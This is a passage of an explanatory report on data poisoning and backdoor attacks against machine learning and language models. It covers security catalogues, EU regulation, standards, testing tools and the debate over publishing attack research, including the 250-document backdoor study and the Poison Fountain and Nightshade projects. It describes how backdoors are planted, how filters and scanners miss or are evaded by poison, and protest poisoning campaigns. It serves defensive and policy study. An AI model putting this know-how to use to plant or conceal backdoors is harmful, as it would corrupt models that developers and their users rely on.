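Vassilev and colleagues credit *BadNets* with the first backdoor poisoning attack. In their short summary, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels, and the classifier learns to connect the patch with the new label. The summary leaves out the dishonest company described in *BadNets*, so it also covers outsiders who can add and relabel images. This generalisation is fair because the attack worked through the training images. The summary doesn't mention how many images the attacker had to alter or how often the attack succeeded.

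The entry then covers later work. Another team blended the trigger into the whole image in the same year. Others kept the labels correct, moved the trigger around, or used real objects such as sunglasses and earrings to fool face recognition. Researchers also planted backdoors in systems that process speech, text and malware.

The defences, including activation clustering, *Neural Cleanse* and Levine and Feizi's voting method, come from the same literature. Vassilev and colleagues also report that neither spectral signatures nor activation clustering worked when researchers attacked malware classifiers with correctly labelled poison. The original papers on these two defences tested other kinds of data, so a security company that had read only those papers might have expected better results.

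Condensing hundreds of papers also introduces mistakes. The taxonomy expands RONI, the spam filter defence from 2008, as "Region of Non-Interest", although its inventors called it "Reject On Negative Impact". This mistake is harmless, but others can spread because catalogues quote one another, so it is safer to check the original paper before relying on a detail.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, from researching a target to causing damage. MITRE began it in 2020 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of ordinary computer attacks. A security team can therefore record a poisoned dataset much as it would a stolen password.

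The July 2026 version defines training data poisoning as adding, removing or changing examples, altering labels, or manipulating feedback or data collection. Fendley and colleagues found that researchers had hardly studied one of these methods, removing examples.

MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised, and the last grade means that someone has used it in a real attack. The grades need careful reading:

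- Training data poisoning counts as realised. The case studies include Tay and VirusTotal, which date from 2016 and 2020.
- Publishing a poisoned dataset for others to download counts only as demonstrated.
- Publishing a poisoned model counts as realised, but here "poisoned" includes files with malicious code hidden in them. Changing a model's parameters, for instance by training it on poisoned data, counts only as demonstrated.

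Attackers putting ordinary malware into model files would be enough for the third grade, so the grade doesn't show that anyone has caught a criminal distributing a model with a trained backdoor.

Research enters ATLAS partly through its case studies, which MITRE labels as either incidents or exercises. One exercise comes from a paper by Microsoft researchers, who found 54 Android apps whose models an attacker could modify to add a backdoor. Companies can also submit cases, and Trend Micro contributed one about an attacker who breaks into a company's cloud systems and could then poison its model. Trend Micro noted that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

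MITRE's advice on defence is brief. It recommends limiting who can reach training data, checking hashes, recording where each dataset came from and how it has changed, and testing models for triggers. It also recommends a bill of materials, which lists everything that went into a system. On data sanitisation, it tells defenders to detect and remove poisoned data, and suggests a filter and a policy against content such as offensive language. Such a filter might have helped Tay, but it can miss a backdoor planted with inoffensive text.

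MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, connects attacks and defences through the files and systems that both involve. Its entry for data poisoning, *Poison Training Data*, lists no such files or systems yet, and MITRE invites readers to contribute some. Researchers have also begun to use ATLAS to organise their own work. For example, *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) applies ATLAS categories to the automated systems that companies use to train and release models.

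### OWASP's list of risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the ten greatest security risks for applications built on language models. Poisoning came fourth in the 2025 edition. The entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, names both attacks on web datasets that Carlini and colleagues described and links to a talk about them.

OWASP's entry on data poisoning wrongly describes split-view and frontrunning poisoning as techniques that exploit "model training dynamics". Both exploit the way people distribute datasets. The entry also leaves out hash checks, the main remedy for split-view poisoning. It recommends version control, which records changes to a dataset but would not reveal that someone had replaced an image before a company downloaded its first copy.

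Some of OWASP's other advice is sound, such as recording where data comes from and vetting suppliers. But the entry mistakenly gives federated learning, which is a way of training models, as an example of an adversarial testing technique. It also recommends anomaly detection without mentioning that attackers who know about such filters can often evade them.

OWASP published a new edition of its LLM Top 10 on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Poisoning fell to fifth place because the risk of giving AI systems too much freedom to act rose from sixth place to third, as ReversingLabs explains, so the drop doesn't mean that OWASP found less poisoning. The poisoning category now also includes attempts to subvert fine-tuning, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

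For the first time, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with incident records. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest.

Practitioners' rankings and the incident records sometimes disagreed sharply. Prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a finished model misleading instructions, came first with practitioners but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies defend against it so actively that few successful attacks reach the databases. That could be true, but the same argument could be used to justify a high rank for almost any risk with few incidents. The records are probably a poor guide to poisoning in any case, because vulnerability databases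 mostly contain flaws that someone has noticed and reported, and a good backdoor is hard to notice.

OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition within 48 hours. This shows interest, but not how many readers changed how they handle their data. An appendix matches each risk with entries in nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, so a company that already uses one of them can find the corresponding advice.

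### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the catalogues, which are voluntary, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data, which the article calls data poisoning.

The article lists model poisoning separately and defines it as an attack on ready-made components used in training. NIST's broader definition also includes the falsified updates that a hijacked phone might send in federated learning. A company that uses both documents therefore can't assume that they use terms the same way.

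Systems count as high-risk because of what people use them for. Software that ranks job applicants is one example, and its makers originally had to comply by August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed that deadline. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the new deadline for systems in eight listed areas is 2 December 2027, and the requirements for risk management and data quality have not changed. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028.

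As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. A related rule, which has applied since 2 August 2026, aligns the Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. Researchers who poison their own models face little legal risk under the Act, because the amended text that Osborne Clarke (2026) published exempts AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research.

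Article 15 will be harder to apply to language models. The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). If a company builds hiring software on another firm's language model, Article 15 applies to the software. But the company usually can't inspect the model's training text, and the available scanners may miss a backdoor in the model. Vassilev and colleagues call protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem".

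### European standards

Article 15 does not specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand or which defences are good enough. The EU leaves such details to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the European Commission has requested and formally recognised, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took on the job of writing standards for the AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. The work ran late, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the postponement.

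A second OWASP project, the AI Exchange, has contributed material to the cybersecurity standard. Its page on attacks during development, *Development-time threats*, tells companies to protect training data with the same care as model parameters and technical documentation.

In 2025 another standards body, ETSI, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which builds on a voluntary British code of practice. ETSI assumes that developers who train on public data will probably discover poison only after training, if at all. It therefore tells them to record where and when they obtained the data. A developer who later hears that someone tampered with a certain website in a certain week can check whether any of its pages were in the training set.

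This requirement is modest, but it suits the evidence better than an order to remove all poison would. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related technique, poison forensics, which traces a wrong answer from the finished model back to the training examples responsible. Records of origin could then show which supplier or website those examples came from.

### Tools that repeat published attacks

A company can test its own models with ready-made versions of published attacks instead of rebuilding each one from the paper. The best-known collection is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library that IBM released in 2018 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. Its attacks include Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor and Witches' Brew, and its defences include RONI, activation clustering and spectral signatures.

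With such a library, the makers of the plant identification app could make the standard experiment a routine test. They would run it on a private copy of their photographs, with and without a defence, and repeat it whenever they changed the training process.

A good result offers only limited reassurance, because the attacks in the library were not designed to defeat the company's own defence. The test also requires training a model several times, which takes little compute for a small image classifier but is infeasible for a large language model.

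Testing tools for language models, such as Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's garak, mostly send hostile prompts to a finished model. They are useful against prompt injection but are unlikely to find a backdoor unless a prompt happens to contain something close to the trigger.

### What practitioners do

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft published *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*, based on interviews at 28 organisations, from small businesses to government bodies. They wanted to hear from both the people who built machine learning systems and those responsible for security. Twenty-five of the organisations said they did not have the right tools to protect their systems. Poisoning worried the organisations more than any other attack, and the interviewers thought publicity around the Tay chatbot might be a reason.

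In 2022, Grosse and colleagues followed with *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners. They found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. This pattern works badly for poisoning, since a victim may never learn of the attack. The same group's 2023 survey, which covered access to training data, came closer to measuring what companies do.

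The 2026 OWASP vote is a more recent indicator of opinion, but it ranks risks and doesn't measure how many companies check hashes or keep records. The table gives the available evidence for the use of each safeguard.

| Measure | Evidence of use |
|---|---|
| Access control | 71.6% of participants in the 2023 survey said that outsiders could not access their training data |
| Hashes for web datasets | The maintainers of six datasets added them after a warning, but the most popular download program checks them only on request |
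| Records of where data came from | Widely recommended, but no count of companies that keep them |
| Filtering | Large developers describe it, mostly as a way to improve quality and remove private or harmful material |
| Scanning model files for malicious code | Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, scans the files that people upload |
| Scanning models for backdoors | Mainly research tests and competitions |
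| Certified training | No known routine use by a large developer |

The measures near the top are ordinary security practice, and companies have other reasons to adopt them. Access control also prevents theft and privacy breaches, and a record of sources helps when someone complains about copyright. They don't require anyone to know what poison looks like, and they leave the model's accuracy alone. (Strict hash checks are an exception if they discard a large part of the dataset.)

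MITRE recommends checking model files for instructions that would run harmful code on the user's computer. A program can recognise many such instructions without knowing how the model behaves. This file scanning differs from backdoor scanning, though the two are easy to confuse. A file can pass the check and still contain a backdoor from poisoned data, because such a backdoor consists only of unusual parameter values.

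Certified training has the strongest guarantees but the least evidence of use, mainly because it makes models less accurate. The loss is considerable with Levine and Feizi's voting method, and few companies would accept it to prevent an attack they have never seen.

MITRE recommends certified methods and groups of diverse models against disguised inputs, but not against poisoned training data. A security team searching ATLAS for advice on poisoning could easily miss the voting defence, even though it is in the NIST taxonomy.

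### What AI developers disclose

Outsiders know little about how the leading AI companies protect their training data. The companies' system cards, which report on the testing and safety of new models, usually contain a short passage on data. In 2025, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4 that it had removed duplicates and used classification to filter the data. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described filters that improved data quality and reduced personal information and harmful content.

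Filters of this kind could remove some poison by accident. Removing duplicates would make it harder to plant hundreds of copies of one document, and a quality filter might discard gibberish. But the descriptions are too general for an outsider to judge whether the filters would stop 250 varied documents. A company could test this by adding harmless documents to its raw data and reporting how many reached the training set.

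The companies may be doing more about poisoning than they disclose. Anthropic helped to run the experiments with 250 documents and Microsoft built a backdoor scanner, so both employ people who understand the problem. Companies also have a security reason to say little. MITRE advises them to limit what they publish about the data and models in their products, because attackers can use those details to plan.

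Regulators will be able to learn more than the public about how companies secure their systems. Once Article 15 applies, makers of high-risk systems will have to describe their cybersecurity measures in technical documentation and show that documentation to the authorities on request, but they will not have to publish it.

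## Whether the details of attacks should be published

AI companies say little about how they protect their training data, partly because attackers could use the details. Researchers who find a new attack face a similar choice, because publishing it helps developers prepare but also lets other people copy it. Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors with 250 documents, concede in their ethics statement that their results could encourage people to attempt poisoning, but argue that the benefits of publishing outweigh this risk.

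### The case for publishing

Their first argument is that the attacks already existed in the literature. The gibberish backdoor came from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), and Carlini and colleagues had already argued that outsiders could tamper with web data. The attack was not new, but the finding that a fixed number of documents can be enough was, and it makes poisoning a large model look much more practical. Rando and Carlini worked on both the 2024 study and the new one, so they had helped write the earlier work that made the new paper look like a small step. Researchers could defend every paper in a long series this way, even if the series as a whole helped attackers a great deal.

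The second argument is that the team did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they had not tested whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. That was correct in October 2025, but later experiments can undermine this kind of argument. In 2026 Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that did survive, although they used about 500,000 documents.

Souly and colleagues also withheld their code and data. This mainly hinders people with little technical skill, since the paper still explains how the team made its poisoned documents. It also hinders defenders, who often test their methods with attack software released by other researchers.

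Souly and colleagues expect publication to help defenders by showing them what is possible. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, likewise says it released the study to raise awareness and prompt others to protect their models. For example, the study cast doubt on the NSA's advice to outnumber poison with clean data. If Souly and colleagues had told only a few large AI companies, everyone else who followed that advice would have had no reason to question it.

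### Can defenders find the poison afterwards?

The statement's most general argument is that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Souly and colleagues conclude that drawing attention to an attack helps defenders more than attackers.

This works only if inspection can find the poison. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and a filter that catches all 250 but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It would flag a million clean documents, or 4,000 for every poisoned one. The developer couldn't read them all, but could delete everything the filter flags and lose only a thousandth of the text. Building a filter that catches poison of an unknown kind is much harder than dealing with these false alarms.

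Ordinary filters are not designed to remove poison. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. The researchers added the comments to stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the steps that developers use to prepare training text. Of the pages whose added comments survived text extraction, 5.5% passed all the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. The filters removed most of the poison, but only because they remove most pages with comments.

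The same study shows how a publication can favour defenders. Text in automated advertisements almost never reached the training data of developers who use standard web archives, whereas about 4% of the simulated comments reached it. A developer can respond by removing all comments, without identifying the poisoned ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In the study's tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims survived with their meaning largely intact.

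If the developer discovers the poison only after training, deleting the documents does not change the model. The study notes that a repair may require training again from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Further training on clean data weakened some of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, and scanners can find some backdoors with fixed responses, but neither method is reliable. The attacker also decides when to use a backdoor's trigger, and many people may have downloaded the model by then.

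Timing helps defenders in one respect, because archives keep dated copies of public web pages. A developer can search those copies for poison years after an attack, but is unlikely to do so without knowing that such attacks are possible.

### The case for restraint

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research reduces misuse and when it increases it. The paper followed a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake text, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. OpenAI's critics, also drawing on computer security, argued that attackers would build such models anyway and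 that defenders needed access to study them. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version to show that holding back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had relied too much on the comparison with software. They suggested asking whether attackers and defenders would have learned the information anyway, and whether they are able to use it. For defenders, it also matters whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to get people to adopt it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it themselves.

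A serious argument against publishing the 250-document finding is that publication tells attackers something they could not have discovered themselves, but adds less for defenders who already know it. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to establish the finding, which only a well-funded organisation could do. Someone who runs a large network of websites could never have carried out the experiment, but can easily understand the result. The defenders include AI companies that can do such experiments themselves, and Anthropic helped with this one. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about Facebook, which had enough experts to discover many threats to its platform without outside help.

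They also reject the argument that a paper adds little to what others have published or soon will. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a fair reply to the first argument in Souly and colleagues' ethics statement, although it can be taken too far. When an attack is already public, withholding a new test of it does not make the attack secret again, and the test may show defenders that the danger is smaller than they thought. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark showed this for several attacks on image classifiers.

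Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They were thinking mainly of AI that imitates people, such as the clone of a chief executive's voice that criminals used in a phone call. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Poisoning exploits a technical process that developers control, so the conclusion does not automatically apply to it.

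The best reply to the case for restraint is that researchers cannot warn every defender privately. Defenders include volunteers who maintain datasets and small firms that fine-tune downloaded models, as well as large companies. A warning that reached all of them would not stay secret.

### Poisoning compared with software flaws

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publishing software flaws usually improves security because programmers can often write a repair, called a patch, within weeks. It removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

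Poisoning research contains examples close to both.

| | Software flaw | Replaced images in a web dataset | Backdoor learned from web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | A patch, often within weeks | File hashes, which may also reject many harmless images | None that works reliably |
| Who has to act | The software's maker | The maintainer and everyone who downloads the dataset | Every developer who trained on the text |
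| Copies already in use | Updates reach many of them | Models trained earlier do not change | Models trained earlier do not change |

The usual practice in computer security, notifying maintainers before publishing an attack, worked fairly well for replaced images. Carlini and colleagues notified the maintainers, and most of them added hashes. For a backdoor learned from web text, delaying publication by a few months would achieve much less, because developers have no patch to install in the meantime. Nobody knows when a reliable repair will exist, so researchers who waited for one might have to keep the attack secret indefinitely. A repair would then be unlikely, because most of the people who could develop it would not know about the problem.

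Publishing a defence can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that someone who knows how a detector works can design an attack to avoid it. They cite Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake news articles. When its developers discarded the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Similarly, Khilar's scan of model parameters failed against models trained to evade it. But keeping a detector secret prevents other researchers from testing it, and many poisoning defences have turned out to be weaker than their designers believed.

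### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 the press reported on Poison Fountain, a project meant to make AI models worse. Its organisers supply a stream of flawed text and computer code, and ask website owners to pass it to the programs that collect training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of the organisers anonymously told The Register, a technology news site, that the project was a weapon and that regulation could no longer stop AI.

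Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), which draws on The Register's reporting, says that five people run the project and that some of them work for major American AI companies. It says the idea is largely based on research Anthropic published the previous October (the study by Souly and colleagues), which the project's supporters took as confirmation that AI systems are easy to subvert. That would be a real example of the risk named in the ethics statement, and withholding the code did not prevent it.

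The study may have encouraged the organisers, but it doesn't show that their plan would work. Souly and colleagues planted a specific behaviour that appeared only with a trigger. Poison Fountain's organisers want to make models worse in general, and Halder and colleagues found that this kind of damage depends on the poison's share of the training text. The 250-document result therefore gives little reason to expect a small amount of flawed code to harm a large model. If the organisers do work for AI companies, they may have known about data poisoning without the paper.

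*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the output had spread. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. Of these, 68% contained at least one serious error, such as a false fact or broken logic. They date the project's release to December 2025, slightly earlier than the press reports do.

They then ran the output through four public sets of filters for training data. The filters for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The filters for text kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1%. Most of the removals came from a single rule requiring most words to contain a letter, which removed real technical documentation at an even higher rate. None of the filters removed text because it was wrong. AI companies use their own filters, which may work better or worse.

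Very little of the output seems to have reached the data that such filters process. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use as a source of text, stored 14 documents from the project's own address, ten of them code and four text. The team found no record in the archive of a website that someone else had set up to distribute the material. The result for code assumes that somebody uploads it to a site such as GitHub, because the code filters work on files from there. The material may also have spread through websites the team did not know about, and AI companies' own crawlers may have collected more.

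Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so they did not measure its effect on any model's behaviour. In January, Landymore and Red Hot Cyber both described the project's likely effect as unknown, and the new study does not answer that question. A fair test would compare a model trained with the material to one trained without it, using amounts similar to those that reach real training data.

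### The wider movement

Proposals to poison data as a protest are older than the research on large language models. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by researchers at Northwestern University that the public use its data as a bargaining chip with technology companies, by withholding it or by supplying meaningless or harmful data. An example is AdNauseam, a browser extension that clicks on every advertisement so that Google cannot tell which ones interest the user. An essay published by Stuff (2026) compares data poisoning with civil disobedience and with sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

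AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers by August. The article's main example is an AI summary from the search engine DuckDuckGo that falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. As in NewsGuard's tests, the false claim may have come from a web search rather than from training.

In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' larger study of 25 other Reddit communities, only 151 of 3,312 posts about action against AI concerned data poisoning. That count excludes most posts about tools that alter images. The developer of Poison Fountain wrote more than half of the posts in the community devoted to it. A few people seem to maintain the tools while most of the others discuss or promote them.

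A public campaign is also easier to defend against than a secret attack, because activists have to announce their addresses to recruit website owners, and developers can exclude those addresses. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used this kind of announcement to trace the output of Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. They searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page from the maze.

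Governments and propagandists have less reason to announce what they are doing. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation researchers DFRLab, found that the number of English-language items from the Pravda network in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to affect language models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, though the items' presence in an archive doesn't show that a model learned from them. The network was already active before Souly and colleagues published, so their paper cannot have inspired it. Knowing whether the minimum for an attack is 250 documents may also make little difference to an organisation that can publish tens of thousands.

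These cases are weak evidence for either side of the publication debate. Red Hot Cyber's account suggests that a paper encouraged one group, but nobody has measured any harm from what the group did. However, a competent attacker who had learned from the literature would probably keep quiet about it, so the lack of confirmed cases is not strong evidence that publication is safe. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage. If poisoned code did make a coding assistant worse, its users and their customers would suffer first.

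### Nightshade

Some artists use data poisoning to protect their work. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, alters images in ways people barely notice. An image generator that trains on enough of these images learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of picture. According to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered images can disrupt what one image generator produces for a particular request. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days.

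Nightshade's developers published what would in other cases be called an attack, along with software that anyone can use. They consider it a defence because artists alter only their own pictures, and the poison harms only developers who train on them. Thomson and Angus, two Australian researchers, argued in 2023 that this kind of data poisoning might be an innovative response to violations of artists' moral rights, rather than a nuisance for technology companies to fix. The argument is strongest when a company has copied the pictures without permission. But a picture can end up in a dataset that many people use, including academics, and the software can't check whether the person altering an image owns it.

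Other researchers soon looked for weaknesses in these protections. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues summarise studies which found that the protection weakens when developers adapt their training, or even when they apply simple image processing first. Rando and Carlini co-wrote one of these studies, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. The usual roles are reversed here, with the artist as the poisoner and the company training the model as the defender, so a paper on defeating the poison may help companies use artists' work against their wishes.

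Souly and colleagues' argument about timing applies better here than to secret backdoors. An artist has to choose the protection before posting a picture, and cannot change copies already downloaded by others. A company can keep those copies until someone finds a way around the protection. The best reason to publish a way around it is that artists might otherwise post work online believing it is safe. The best objection is that the warning comes too late for pictures already public, while the method works on all of them.

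### Publishing only part of the work

Researchers can publish some parts of their work on an attack and withhold others. Shevlane and Dafoe list parts that can be released separately, including the basic results, the detailed results, the code, the data, the trained models and easy-to-use tools. Withholding the code mainly affects people with less skill, because experts can often rebuild it from a paper. Withholding a trained model affects people who cannot afford to train their own. Researchers can also release defensive tools first, or share sensitive material only with other scientists.

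The studies in this field have made different choices:

- Carlini and colleagues notified dataset maintainers before publishing their study of web datasets.
- Souly and colleagues published their results and methods but withheld code and data.
- The researchers behind *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* never posted poison on real websites, but they released their code. Developers can use it to check which sources are exposed, and attackers might use it for the same purpose.
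- Zhang, Jiang and colleagues released no collection of poisoned material. However, they report which features of a page each public filter responds to, which is useful both for improving a filter and for getting past it.

The last example shows how hard it is to publish results without giving instructions for the attack. An attacker can often learn something from an explanation detailed enough for a defender to repair the weakness. Researchers can still leave out the finished poisoned data, because defenders seldom need it to understand the weakness. Defenders do need it for testing, but they could request it privately. Grover's developers took this approach for a time with their largest model, which other researchers had to request by email.

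### Conference rules and flaw reports

The main conferences leave most of these decisions to authors but ask them to explain their choices. In recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which published Carlini and colleagues' study of web datasets, has told authors who find a vulnerability in a deployed system to notify those affected, and it considers 45 to 90 days before publication reasonable. Since 2025, USENIX Security has required papers to discuss their ethics, and it expects authors to share their code and data unless they can justify withholding them.

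Machine learning conferences put more emphasis on possible misuse. NeurIPS has a code of ethics and a checklist where authors answer questions about harmful uses of their work and safeguards for releasing risky data or models. Reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. ICLR also has a code of ethics and encourages authors to include an ethics statement.

These rules fit some poisoning research poorly. Ninety days may be long enough to add hashes to a dataset, but not to retrain a large language model. The security conferences' disclosure rules are also written for vulnerable systems that have an owner. Souly and colleagues had no single company to notify, because they attacked mostly models they had trained themselves and their finding could affect any developer who uses web text. USENIX Security also prefers shared code, so authors have to justify withholding it, even though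 Souly and colleagues count withholding code as a safeguard.

Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would use a standard form, and AI companies would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to take legal action against people who investigate in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to all the companies it might affect. The centre would be the most useful part of the system against poisoning, because many developers train on the same web pages. If someone discovered poisoned text on a website, the centre could warn all of them at once, and those that keep records of where their data came from could check whether they had used it.
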